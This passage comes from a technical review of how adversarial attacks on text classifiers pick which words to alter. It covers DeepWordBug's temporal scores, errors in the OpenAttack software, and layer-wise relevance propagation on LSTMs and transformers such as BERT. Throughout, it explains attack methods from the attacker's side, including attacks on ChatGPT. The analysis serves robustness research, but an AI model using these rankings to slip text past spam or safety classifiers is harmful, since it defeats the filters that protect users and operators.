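| MultiNLI, matched set | 3 | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

The older networks did worse. On IMDB, the attack lowered an LSTM's accuracy from 89.8% to 0.3% by altering 5.1% of the words, and it lowered a convolutional network's accuracy to 0%. Fake news was the hardest dataset to attack for all three networks. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake but much harder to make it label a fake article as real.

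Later researchers obtained similar results on the movie-review sentences. The fall in BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% means the attack succeeded on about 87% of the sentences that BERT had classified correctly. The same calculation gives about 89% for the run by Lv and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues report 90.5%. All of these models are small by current standards. The BERT that Jin and colleagues attacked has 110 million parameters, and its results are weak evidence of how a current large language model would respond.

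The success rates also count some altered texts whose correct label may have changed. Human judges labelled 100 altered movie-review sentences and 100 altered SNLI pairs, and their labels matched those of the original texts in 92% and 85% of cases, respectively. Labels are easier to change for sentence pairs because a near-synonym can change how the two sentences are related. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a premise about a running kid entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running".

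The judges also rated grammar from 1 to 5. The altered movie-review sentences averaged 4.01, and the originals averaged 4.22. In the earlier manuscript, the altered sentences averaged only 3.31, although the attack's automatic results on that dataset were identical. The ratings therefore seem to depend a good deal on the judges or the sample they saw, so the small 0.21 gap is weak evidence that the attack leaves the grammar intact.

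## Temporal scores from the beginning and the end of the text

Replacing or deleting one word leaves all the others in place. In the worked example, "good" scores 0 because "superb" is still in the text and makes up for its absence. Gao and colleagues also propose scores computed with everything on one side of the word removed. They call these temporal scores because a recurrent network processes a text one word at a time.

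### The head, tail and combined scores

The temporal head score compares the text up to and including a word with the text that stops just before it:

head score of word i = F(x₁, …, xᵢ) − F(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The idea suits an LSTM, which updates its memory with every word and computes its output from the memory after the last one. If the text ended at word i, the output would be F for the first i words. The head score is therefore the change in this output when word i is added to the words before it.

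Its weakness, as Gao and colleagues point out, is that it judges a word only by what comes before it, though the words that follow often matter too. They therefore add the temporal tail score, which works from the other end:

tail score of word i = F(xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ)

The combined score adds the two:

combined score = head score + λ × tail score

Here λ is a constant that the attacker chooses. Like the deletion score, the head and tail scores are marginal contributions, meaning changes in F when a word is added to a given set of other words. For the head and tail scores, however, this set is different for every word.

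In the made-up classifier, an empty text has F = 0.5, and "good plot superb cast dull ending" gives these scores with λ = 1:

| Word | F up to and including the word | Head score | F from the word to the end | Tail score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.381 |
| plot | 0.881 | 0 | 0.881 | 0 | 0 |
| superb | 0.953 | 0.072 | 0.881 | 0.612 | 0.684 |
| cast | 0.953 | 0 | 0.269 | 0 | 0 |
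| dull | 0.881 | −0.072 | 0.269 | −0.231 | −0.303 |
| ending | 0.881 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The head score ranks "good" first only because it comes before "superb" in the text, although the praise filter gives "superb" a higher value. Reading "good" raises F from 0.5 to 0.881. Reading "superb" afterwards raises praise only from 2 to 3, which adds 0.072 to F. If the two words swap places, "superb" gets a head score of 0.453 and "good" gets 0.

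The tail score builds the text up from the end. Adding "superb" to "cast dull ending", which the classifier labels negative, raises F from 0.269 to 0.881. Adding "good" last does not raise F further, because "superb" is already there.

The combined score ranks "superb" and "good" first and second. These are the two words the attacker has to misspell, so the label changes after 2 alterations, compared with an average of 3.5 under the replacement score. The combined score also works when the two words swap positions, giving 0.602 to "superb" and 0.462 to "good". When two words overlap, the head score credits the weaker one only if it comes before the stronger one, and the tail score credits it only if it comes after, so adding the scores covers both orders.

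The combined score also handles two equally strong words. If "great", also worth 3, replaces "good", the combined scores are 0.453 for "great" and 0.612 for "superb". It fails with three equally strong words in a row, because the middle one has an equal on each side and scores 0 from both directions.

Negation can give a word head and tail scores with opposite signs. In "not bad", "bad" has a head score of 0.381 because it completes a phrase that the classifier classifies as positive. Its tail score is −0.381 because "bad" on its own is negative. With λ = 1 the two scores cancel, so the combined score is 0 for "bad" and 0.762 for "not".

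In an earlier version of the paper, the text and the printed algorithm disagree on the sign of the tail score. The text defines the score as above, but the algorithm subtracts in the opposite order, so its combined score is the head score minus λ times the tail score. Implementing the algorithm as printed would give "superb" a score of −0.540 in the example and put it at the bottom of the list, below "dull" at 0.159. The mistake is probably only in the printed algorithm, because the combined score performed best in that version's experiments.

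### Can one pass give all the head scores?

In the same earlier version, Gao and colleagues write that one forward pass of the recurrent network gives the head scores of all the words, so the scores take little computation. The arithmetic is correct for a network that reads in one direction, because the memory after word i depends only on the first i words. Applying the network's final layer to the memory after each word therefore gives F for every beginning of the text.

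But a black-box attacker cannot do this, because the service returns only one output for the whole text. To learn F for the first three words, the attacker has to submit those three words as a separate text.

The claim also fails for a bidirectional LSTM, even if the attacker can see inside it. Half of such a network processes the text from the last word to the first, so its state at word i already depends on all the later words. Computing F for the first i words therefore requires running that half again from word i. In that version, Gao and colleagues attack both a one-directional and a bidirectional LSTM, and according to their code page, the word-based model they trained on the larger datasets is also bidirectional. Their other target, a convolutional network, does not build up a state word by word.

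The number of queries for a text of n words is easy to count:

- The head scores take n queries, one for each beginning of the text, with the full text as the longest.
- The tail scores take n as well, one for each ending.
- The combined score takes 2n − 1, because the two sets share the full text.

The first word's head score and the last word's tail score also need F on an empty text. If the service accepts an empty text, the combined score takes 2n queries. Gao and colleagues give an average of about 216 words for IMDB reviews, so the combined score takes around 431 queries for a typical review. The replacement score takes n + 1, or about 217. The head score alone saves no queries compared with the replacement score, and the combined score takes about twice as many.

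If a service charges by the word, however, the temporal scores cost less than the replacement score, because most of their queries are short. The beginnings and endings together contain n² words, while the replacement score requires n² + n. For the six-word example, the totals are 36 and 42 words.

An attacker with their own network could make better use of the single pass by ranking and altering the words on that network, then sending the finished text to the target. Gao and colleagues did not test the head score this way, but they did transfer texts made with the combined score between networks. Texts made to fool their one-directional LSTM cut the bidirectional LSTM's accuracy from 86.7% to 37.5%, while attacking the bidirectional LSTM directly cut it to 25.8%.

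### The DeepWordBug experiment

The later version of the paper compares the scores on eight datasets. They cover news topics, encyclopedia topics, Yahoo! Answers questions, Enron spam, and reviews from Amazon and Yelp. Each review site has two datasets, one labelled by stars and one labelled as positive or negative. The attacker could make at most 30 character edits per text. The targets were the word-level LSTM and a character-level convolutional network.

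Gao and colleagues added two baselines. One picks words at random, and the other picks those with the largest gradient, which requires white-box access. The table gives the mean relative fall in accuracy over the eight datasets, so a fall from 90% to 45% counts as 50%:

| How the attack chose what to alter | Word LSTM | Character CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.82% | 10.97% |
| Gradient | 16.46% as printed, about 21% corrected | 22.06% |
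| Replacement score | 63.02% | 48.58% |
| Head score | 44.40% | 11.05% |
| Tail score | 68.05% | 31.79% |
| Combined score | 64.38% | 30.35% |

On AG's News, the gradient attack lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 90.5% to 48.5%, a relative fall of 46%, but the paper prints 10.13%. Correcting this figure raises the mean fall from 16.46% to about 21%. The gradient still does far worse than any of the four black-box scores on the LSTM.

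Gao and colleagues conclude that the gradient is not a good measure of a word's importance. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the size of the gradient is a poor guide for this particular attack, where each misspelling changes the input too much for the gradient to predict its effect reliably. On Enron spam, however, the gradient attack lowered the character CNN's accuracy by 27.84%, more than attacks using any of the four scores.

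On the word LSTM, the tail score did best on average, but its lead over the combined and replacement scores was small. The replacement score varied least across datasets, with a standard deviation of 4.94 points, compared with 6.77 for the tail score and 9.56 for the combined score. It also needs about half as many queries as the combined score.

On the character CNN, the replacement score beat the tail score on all eight datasets. The head score did no better than random choice on average. It was ahead on six datasets, mostly by a point or two, and well behind on the other two. On one of those two, Amazon reviews labelled by stars, the head score lowered accuracy by 4.89% and random choice by 16.53%.

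Against this network, the attack ranks and alters characters instead of words, replacing each attacked character with a space. A head score then compares, for example, "good plot supe" with "good plot sup", so much of what it measures may be the network's response to a broken word. Calculating the replacement score changes only one character and leaves the rest of the word readable. This could explain why the replacement score does better, but the paper does not test it.

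For the word-level LSTM, the results probably depend largely on the ranking rather than on how the attack alters the words. Gao and colleagues found that the kind of misspelling made little difference, except for swapping two letters, which uses two edits instead of one.

However, the edit limit is high enough for the attack to misspell up to 30 words, since changing one letter counts as one edit. AG's News articles average only 43 words, according to Jin and colleagues, so almost any ranking would reach most of an article. On short texts, the experiment is therefore weak evidence about which score best finds the two or three most important words.

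These results are also for text whose spelling has not been corrected. On one four-label dataset, inserting a letter into each chosen word lowered accuracy from 88.45% to 12.28%, and a simple spelling corrector raised it to 82.07%. Deleting two letters from each chosen word was harder to undo, and accuracy with the corrector was only 33.67%.

### An earlier experiment with a different winner

The earlier version of the paper reports a smaller experiment, in which Gao and colleagues misspelled 20 words per text and compared the temporal scores with the deletion score. The table gives the accuracy that remained, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

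| Dataset and network | No attack | Random | Deletion score | Head score | Tail score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, one-directional LSTM | 86.30% | 84.00% | 55.30% | 72.70% | 56.10% | 41.60% |
| IMDB, bidirectional LSTM | 86.70% | 84.40% | 55.00% | 48.10% | 33.20% | 25.80% |
| Enron, one-directional LSTM | 99.10% | 74.52% | 82.24% | 73.17% | 69.88% | 44.79% |
| Enron, bidirectional LSTM | 98.84% | 75.48% | 82.63% | 72.78% | 69.88% | 39.96% |

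Here the combined score is the strongest by a wide margin in all four cases. On Enron, it left the LSTMs with 40% to 45% accuracy, compared with 70% for the tail score. In the later experiment, the tail score did better on Enron, leaving the word LSTM with 25.8% accuracy, compared with 48.1% for the combined score. The larger budget could explain why the tail score improved, but not why the combined score did slightly worse. The value of λ, the trained network or the code may have changed. These experiments do not show which of the two scores is better.

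The deletion score did worse than random on Enron. Gao and colleagues suggest that it performs badly because it ignores the order in which the network processes the words. The later experiment makes this doubtful, because the replacement score also ignores that order but reduced the Enron classifier's accuracy to 39.1%.

The unknown token may offer a better explanation. About 70% of its appearances in the Enron data are in spam, so a misspelling both removes a word and pushes the email towards "spam". The replacement score measures both effects, while the deletion, head and tail scores measure only the loss of the word. However, the head and tail scores did not fall as far behind on Enron as the deletion score did, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

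### Why the tail score beats the head score

The tail score outperformed the head score in all four cases of the earlier experiment and, on average, against both networks in the later one. Gao and colleagues make only the general remark that later words matter. The explanation below is conjecture, checked against their numbers.

One possible reason is the LSTM's memory. The tail score includes all the words after a given word, so it measures how much of that word's effect remains at the end of the text, where the network produces the output an attacker needs to change. The head score measures the effect immediately after the word, before later words can weaken or overwrite it.

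This is probably not the main reason, because the advantage hardly shrinks in a bidirectional LSTM, where half of the network finishes at the first word. On IMDB, the tail score leads by 16.6 points in the one-directional LSTM and by 14.9 in the bidirectional one. It also leads in the character CNN, which has no recurrent memory.

A second possibility is that the decisive words tend to come late. F changes most easily near an even split and less easily as it approaches 1, so the head score favours words near the beginning and the tail score favours words near the end. Reviewers often close with a verdict ("would not go back"), which would help the tail score.

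The head score also did worse than the tail score against the character CNN on AG's News, lowering accuracy by 17.66% compared with 34.90%, even though news reports usually state their topic at the start, which should favor the head score. Position may still matter for reviews. Comparing the two scores on reviews with their sentences in reverse order could test this.

Both scores also depend on how the classifier handles fragments. Deleting a word leaves nearly the whole text, but a beginning or an ending lacks half of the words on average, and the shortest are a single word. Feng and colleagues found that networks could be highly confident about such fragments. Beginnings resemble ordinary writing that breaks off, while endings often start mid-sentence. This difference would favour the head score, so it does not explain the result either.

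### Who has used temporal scores since

Later writers often present DeepWordBug in terms of the combined score. The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) describes the attack by that score alone. The score is used less often than it is described.

In *A Deep Marginal-Contrastive Defense against Adversarial Attacks on 1D Models*, Hassanin, Moustafa and Tahtali (2020) used all four scores to test a defence. They trained a character CNN with a loss that pushes the labels further apart inside the network, then attacked it on the same eight datasets with the same limit of 30 edits. For the undefended network, they reprinted Gao and colleagues' published accuracies for the four scores, so only the results on the defended network are new.

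Averaged over the datasets, the defended network kept 61% accuracy under the replacement score, 70% under the tail score, 73% under the combined score and 82% under the head score. The scores had the same order of strength in the original experiment, so the head score's poor result is less likely to be an accident of one trained network, although both experiments used the same kind of network and the same data.

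The two main software frameworks do not make it easy to test temporal scores further. Gao and colleagues' own code includes all their scores, but they now direct users to TextAttack. TextAttack's version of DeepWordBug uses the framework's general word-importance search, which computes no temporal score, although a comment in the code mentions the combined score. Unlike the original attack, this version also tries several misspellings of each word and keeps the best.

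Papers that run DeepWordBug through TextAttack therefore report results for a different attack. *DA^3* (2023), which proposes an attack on language models, describes DeepWordBug as using two scoring functions. But it runs its baselines in TextAttack with the default settings, so its DeepWordBug results are not evidence about temporal scores.

OpenAttack does offer the head, tail and combined scores, but its code contains errors that make them useless for ranking:

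- It alters the words with the smallest numbers first. This is right for its default, the replacement option, which records the F that remains after each replacement. The temporal options record the size of the change in F, so the attack starts with the words that matter least.
- It drops the sign of the change, so "dull" counts as much as a word that supports the label equally strongly.
- It never queries the empty text and gives the first word 0. In the example, "good" loses its whole head score.
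- It assigns every tail score to the following word. The 0.612 that belongs to "superb" goes to "cast".

None of this affects users who keep the default. Anyone who used the framework to compare temporal scores with the replacement score would have found the temporal scores worse than they are.

None of these sources tests a correctly computed temporal score on a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and current language models. The original code supports only recurrent and convolutional networks. The head score was inspired by the LSTM's word-by-word memory, which BERT lacks because it can use all the other words at once when processing each word. GPT-style models are closer to the LSTM because they process each word using only the words before it. One pass could give all the head scores if the classifier's final layer were applied at every word, but this again requires access to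 the model's internals.

The closest candidate for a test of the head and tail scores is *AdaptiveWordBug* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which argues that any single score misjudges some texts. It combines three scores that depend on the target classifier with one that does not, and adjusts the four weights to each text, whereas the combined head and tail score uses one fixed λ. It reports better results than its baselines in attacks on Chinese BERT and ChatGPT. The abstract does not state whether the three scores include temporal ones. Even if they do, better results would not show how much the head or tail score contributed unless the attack were also run without it.

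## How layer-wise relevance propagation assigns relevance to words

The replacement, deletion and temporal scores all compare the classifier's outputs on two texts. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only the original text. It divides the network's output score among the words by passing shares backwards through the network, one layer at a time. The share that reaches a word is its relevance. A word with a positive share supports the label, and a word with a negative share counts against it.

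LRP is a white-box method because it requires the network's weights and the value of every neuron. But it scores every word with one forward pass and one backward pass, whereas the replacement score requires a separate query for each word.

### The propagation rule

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method to show which pixels led an image classifier to its decision. The paper defines the method by a conservation property, under which the relevances of the neurons in each layer, from the output down to the input, add up to the output score f(x).

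Suppose neuron j adds up contributions from the layer below. Neuron i contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢ × wᵢⱼ, its own value times the weight of the connection, and the contributions add up to zⱼ. If neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, it passes this share to neuron i:

share of i from j = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Neuron i usually feeds several neurons, so its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them. The calculation starts at the output neuron, which is given the relevance f(x), and ends at the input. If a neuron applies an activation function to its sum, such as one that turns negative sums into 0, the relevance passes through that function unchanged.

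More than one rule satisfies conservation. Bach and colleagues point out that a rule could also share out the relevance according to the absolute size of each contribution. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to an output of 2, that rule gives them 1.5 and 0.5. These still add up to 2, but the second input now seems to support an output that it lowers. The proportional rule gives them 3 and −1.

The proportional rule has a problem when a neuron's inputs almost cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −2.99 to a neuron with relevance 2. The sum is 0.01, so the shares are 600 and −598, which would swamp everything else in the ranking. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small stabilising term ε, which moves the denominator away from zero:

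share of i from j = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

With ε = 0.01, the shares become 300 and −299. They add up to 1, so the stabiliser has absorbed half of the relevance. A larger ε shrinks the extreme shares further but loses more of the total.

A neuron's bias, the constant it adds to its inputs, can absorb relevance too, or the rule can spread the bias equally over the inputs. The earlier "not bad" example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose the praise filter reaches its 4 by adding 4 for "not", 4 for "bad" and a bias of −4, so that neither word alone has any effect on it. The blame filter still scores "bad" at 2, and z is 2.

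- If the bias keeps its own share, each word gets 4 from the praise filter, and "bad" also gets −2 from the blame filter. "Not" ends up with 4 and "bad" with 2, three times the output in total.
- If the rule spreads the bias over both words, each gets 2 from the praise filter. "Not" ends up with 2 and "bad" with 0, which add up to the output.

"Not" ranks first either way, but only the first version treats "bad" as evidence for a positive label.

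Bach and colleagues also propose a rule that divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions, multiplying the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, where α + β = 1. For the contributions 3 and −1, setting α = 2 and β = −1 gives 4 and −2, while setting both to ½ gives 1 and 1, a tie. All of these results satisfy conservation, so an LRP ranking is well defined only once the rule and its settings are known.

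### From neurons to words

Applying LRP to text classifiers takes two more steps. In a max-pooling layer, the neuron with the largest value receives all the relevance, a rule known as winner-take-all. At the input, each word is a vector, and LRP assigns a relevance to each coordinate. The word's relevance is the sum of these values, which can be positive or negative. For example, if the two coordinates of a word's vector receive 4 and −1, the word's relevance is 3.

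The calculation for "good plot superb cast dull ending" goes as follows:

1. The output is z = praise − blame = 3 − 1 = 2, so the output neuron has relevance 2.
2. The praise filter contributes 3 to z and receives 3/2 × 2 = 3. The blame filter contributes −1 and receives −1/2 × 2 = −1.
3. The praise filter's maximum came from "superb", which receives the whole 3. The blame filter's maximum came from "dull", which receives the whole −1.
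4. "Good", "plot", "cast" and "ending" were not the maximum in either filter, so they receive 0.

The relevances add up to 2, as conservation requires, and rank the words in the same order as the deletion score. LRP also misses "good", because the backward pass does not record that it would have come second.

The calculation divides z, not the probability F. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) likewise starts from the unnormalised score that the network computes for one label before converting the scores to probabilities. With several labels, this can mislead an attacker, because a word that adds 5 to every label's score has high relevance for the predicted label, yet removing it would leave all the probabilities the same.

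An attacker can avoid this by dividing the difference between two labels' scores among the words. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) divides the difference between a sentiment classifier's positive and negative outputs in this way to look for bias, by seeing which names push the prediction toward either label.

### How relevance differs from a gradient score

The usual gradient score for a word sums the squared derivatives of the output with respect to each coordinate of the word's vector. It measures how strongly the output changes when the vector changes slightly, whereas relevance measures how much of the current output the propagation rule attributes to the word.

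In the made-up classifier, each word's vector can simply hold its praise value and its blame value:

| Word | LRP relevance | Derivative of z that is not zero | Squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 3 | 1, for the praise value | 1 |
| dull | −1 | −1, for the blame value | 1 |
| good, plot, cast or ending | 0 | none | 0 |

"Superb" and "dull" tie for first when words are ranked by squared gradient, because squaring removes the sign and the derivative does not depend on the word's own value, which is 3 for "superb" and 1 for "dull". An attacker who used this ranking would have an even chance of starting with "dull", and misspelling that word would help the classifier.

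Multiplying each derivative by the word's value gives a score known as gradient × input. It is 3 × 1 = 3 for "superb" and 1 × −1 = −1 for "dull", which matches LRP. The two agree because, in a network built from sums, max-pooling and activation functions that only cut off negative values, an active neuron's relevance is its value zⱼ times the derivative of the output with respect to it. The LRP rule then divides by zⱼ, which cancels it and leaves xᵢ times a derivative. In such a network, the two methods differ only through the bias and the stabiliser. For this reason, Ali and colleagues treat gradient × input as a basic form of LRP.

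### The first tests on text

In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016), Arras, Horn and colleagues say they were the first to apply LRP to language. Their classifier sorted posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, into 20 topics. It was a convolutional network with 800 filters, each covering two consecutive words. It labelled 80.19% of the test posts correctly.

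They then took the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 tokens and scored the words of each post once, on the full text, for the correct topic. They deleted words one after another by setting their vectors to zero, in the order given by LRP, by the squared gradient or at random, and tracked the accuracy:

- On posts that the network had classified correctly, they deleted the highest-scoring words first. Accuracy fell fastest with LRP, less fast with the squared gradient and slowest at random.
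- On posts that it had misclassified, they deleted the lowest-scoring words first. Accuracy rose most with LRP, while deleting by squared gradient did less than deleting at random.

When LRP gives a word a strongly negative relevance, the word counts against the correct topic, so deleting it helps the network classify the text correctly. A squared gradient cannot be negative, and its lowest values mark words that have almost no effect. In one post, LRP gave "ride" a strongly negative relevance for topics other than motorcycles, whereas the gradient score was mildly positive.

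In their longer study, Arras and colleagues repeated the tests with filters that cover one, two or three words, deleting up to 50 words per post. LRP again performed best. They also deleted the words most relevant to the wrong prediction from misclassified posts, and accuracy rose most when LRP was used to rank the words. On correctly classified posts, the networks with two- and three-word filters lost accuracy faster than the one with single-word filters. Arras and colleagues think this is because deleting a word also makes its neighbours harder for these networks to interpret.

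The test on correctly classified posts matters most to an attacker, because those are the texts worth attacking. There is fairly good evidence that LRP ranks words better than the squared gradient on these posts, although judging scores by deletion is partly circular. The evidence that the layer-by-layer method itself is responsible is weaker, because neither study tested gradient × input, which should rank words almost identically in this kind of network. LRP's advantage may come entirely from keeping the sign and the word's own value. Neither study tested the deletion score either.

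### Gates in an LSTM

The proportional rule covers neurons that add up their inputs, but an LSTM also multiplies neurons together. Each of its gates takes a value between 0 and 1 and multiplies another neuron, called the source, to set how much of the source's value the network keeps. A product has no separate contributions to compare, so these multiplications need another rule.

*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras et al., 2017) gives all of the product's relevance to the source and none to the gate. The gate still matters because it affects how much relevance the product receives. Suppose the source is 4 and the output adds the product to other terms. If the gate is 0.5, the product is 2 and receives a relevance of 2, which goes to the source. If the gate is 0.1, the product is 0.4 and the source receives 0.4.

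One drawback is that a word gets no relevance for opening or closing a gate. That could be a problem for negations, which often work by changing the effect of other words, but the published examples suggest that the method can still handle them. When the label to explain was "very negative", the "n't" in "don't waste your money" had negative relevance because it softens "waste", while "n't" before a favourable word such as "funny" had positive relevance.

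Arras and colleagues tested the rule on a bidirectional LSTM that sorted movie-review sentences into five sentiment labels with 46.3% accuracy. They used 1,849 sentences of at least 10 words and deleted up to five words from each. Deleting words by their LRP relevance again lowered accuracy fastest on correctly classified sentences and raised it most on misclassified ones. On the misclassified sentences, the squared gradient again did worse than random deletion. Letting the biases absorb relevance worked slightly better than strictly conserving it by spreading their share over the inputs.

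Across the whole test set, the words with the highest LRP scores for "very positive" included "funnier", "charm" and "polished". The highest-scoring words under the squared gradient included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully", which clearly affect the sentiment but make it more negative.

The same study supports the idea that the decisive words come late, at least in movie reviews, which may help explain why the temporal tail score beats the head score. In sentences of at least 19 words, most of the relevance fell in the second half for every label except "neutral". Arras and colleagues suggest that reviewers tend to introduce the film first and judge it at the end.

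### What attention and layer normalisation break

Transformers contain two operations that the earlier rules do not handle well. The first is attention, which replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of all the words' vectors. The network computes a match score for each pair of words, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A word therefore affects the average both through its own vector and through the weights.

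Ali and colleagues found that with gradient × input, the total relevance coming out of an attention layer generally differs from the total that went in. The gap depends on how closely the match scores vary with the vectors being averaged. Since the network computes the scores from those same vectors, some gap is likely. As a result, the ranking gives some attention layers too much influence and others too little.

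Layer normalisation causes a more severe loss. It subtracts the mean from a set of values and divides by their standard deviation, with a small constant ε added to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Ali and colleagues show that gradient × input keeps only this fraction of the relevance:

1 − variance / (ε + variance)

With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, the fraction of relevance that remains is about 0.00001, so nearly all of it disappears. Summed over all the inputs, gradient × input measures the effect of scaling them together. Doubling every input leaves the normalised values almost the same, so this sum is close to zero even though the layer passes on all the information.

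Their fix resembles the rule for LSTM gates. They treat the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants during the backward pass only, which turns attention and normalisation into weighted sums, so the proportional rule applies. For example, if an attention layer averages the values 2 and 2 with weights 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 2, and a relevance of 2 divides into 1.8 and 0.2. In practice, a programmer marks these quantities as constants and runs ordinary gradient × input.

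Ali and colleagues tested the repair in two ways. In the activation test, they started from a text made up entirely of unknown tokens and restored the real words, most relevant first. The score is the area under the curve of the correct label's probability, so higher is better. In the pruning test, they removed the words with the smallest relevance first and measured the squared change in the output, so lower is better. The second dataset consists of movie-review sentences:

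| Method | Activation, IMDB | Activation, sentences | Pruning, IMDB | Pruning, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 2.16 | 3.97 |
| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.87 | 2.10 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.77 | 2.02 |
| Constant normalising factor | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.69 | 1.78 |
| Both constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.65 | 1.56 |

Most of the gain comes from correcting how relevance passes through layer normalisation. Holding only the attention weights constant made the activation result on IMDB slightly worse. Gradient × input was already far better than a random order, so the lost relevance distorts the ranking but doesn't make it useless. Neither test imitates an attack, which would start from the full text and alter the most relevant words.

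### Sending relevance through the attention weights

If the attention weights are treated as constants, a word that matters mainly because it directs attention to another word gets no relevance for that effect. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) therefore propagates relevance through the weights as well.

When the network multiplies an attention weight by a value from a word's vector, their rule gives half of the product's relevance to each. The half that reaches the weights must then pass back through softmax to the match scores. Let mᵢ be the match score of word i, sᵢ its attention weight and Rᵢ the relevance of that weight. The match score then receives

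mᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × total relevance of all the weights).

The bracket is zero when a weight holds exactly its proportional share of the total relevance, so only departures from that share count. Some relevance is not assigned to any word. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this loss is justified because softmax gives every word a weight of 1/N even when all N match scores are zero, so part of its output does not come from the input. They also argue that rules that enforce strict conservation here can produce unstable numbers.

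"AttnLRP: Attention-Aware Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers" reports that, on image models and the language models LLaMA 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5, its method ranked inputs more faithfully than the alternatives, including methods that repeatedly alter the input. The accompanying software library, LXT, includes examples for LLaMA.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in the half-and-half rule, which splits a product's relevance equally between its two factors. For example, a network can compute 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 in different orders. If it multiplies 2 and 3 first, the relevances of 2, 3 and 4 are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they are 12, 6 and 6. LRP therefore ranks the inputs differently even though the function is the same. A deletion score would be 24 for each number in both cases, because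 setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

To see whether this happens in a trained network, they built two versions of an image classifier with attention simplified by omitting softmax. The versions shared weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. Their relevances had a correlation of 0.79, where identical relevances would give 1. An ordinary transformer applies softmax between the multiplications, which prevents this direct test, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

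### How well the transformer rules rank words

In a purely linear classifier, LRP and deletion agree exactly. If the made-up classifier added up the words' values instead of keeping each filter's maximum, "good" would have relevance 2, and deleting it would lower z by 2. You et al. measured how closely the two methods agree in BERT. They masked one token at a time, recorded the fall in the label's unnormalised score, and correlated these falls with the tokens' relevances.

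They also masked tokens cumulatively, starting with the most important, and summarised how far the score fell. A lower number means a stronger ranking. For comparison, they included integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, and attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers. The table gives their results on movie-review sentences and on IMDB reviews:

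| Ranking | Correlation with deletion, sentences | Cumulative masking, sentences | Correlation with deletion, IMDB | Cumulative masking, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion score | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | −0.94 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | −3.02 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −2.64 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 2.70 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 1.38 |

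You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error, because skipping it raises the correlation on sentences from 0.22 to 0.52. When they skipped it in only some layers, the middle and later ones made the most difference. They suspect that the rule fails where attention is nearly even, because the derivative of softmax is then a poor guide to which word matters, even though removing a word entirely could still have a large effect.

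That conclusion treats the deletion score as the standard, but the masking results suggest that the score is a poor one. On both datasets, masking by either kind of LRP lowered BERT's output further than masking by deletion score. On sentences, AttnLRP agreed less with the deletion score than the simpler version did, but gave the stronger ranking. The deletion score may do worse because it misses redundancy. LRP can divide relevance among redundant tokens, at least where the network adds their contributions instead of keeping only the maximum.

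For an attacker with access to the weights, this is the most encouraging result for LRP, because it gives a stronger ranking than deletion with a fraction of the computation. But masking tokens differs from replacing words with synonyms, and results on BERT, or on the 2022 and 2023 language models that Achtibat and colleagues tested, may not carry over to current systems.

### Other rules and newer software

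"LRP for transformers" refers to a range of methods. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to find out which of a transformer's attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, matter. It stopped the backward pass at the heads, so it did not score words. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations also left out the relevance rule for the activation functions between attention layers. Two papers that report an LRP ranking may therefore have used different scores.

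The rules may still be incomplete. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) describes positional attribution as the missing part. A transformer receives each word's position as well as its identity, so a method that traces relevance only to the word vectors omits the position's contribution to the output.

Other recent work makes LRP easier to run. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which uses the record of operations that deep-learning software keeps to compute gradients. It works backward through this record from the output, passing on an operation's relevance once all of that relevance has arrived. Its rules apply to basic operations rather than whole layers, so it is not limited to one kind of network. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a shorter method for forecasting models, multiplying the input by a gradient computed with modified rules at the attention and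 normalisation layers. This takes a single backward pass, so a white-box attacker can now obtain relevances with about the same effort as ordinary gradients.

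## Xu and Du's attack and others guided by explanation methods

Bach and colleagues designed LRP to explain a classifier's decisions, but an attacker can also use it to find the words that support a label and alter them. Xu and Du (2020) call attacks that choose words this way "explanation-based" in *Adversarial attacks on text classification models using layer‐wise relevance propagation*. They replace the word-selection step of existing attacks with LRP and report that this notably improves the attacks. They also propose their own attack, LRPTricker.

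### LRP as the first step of an attack

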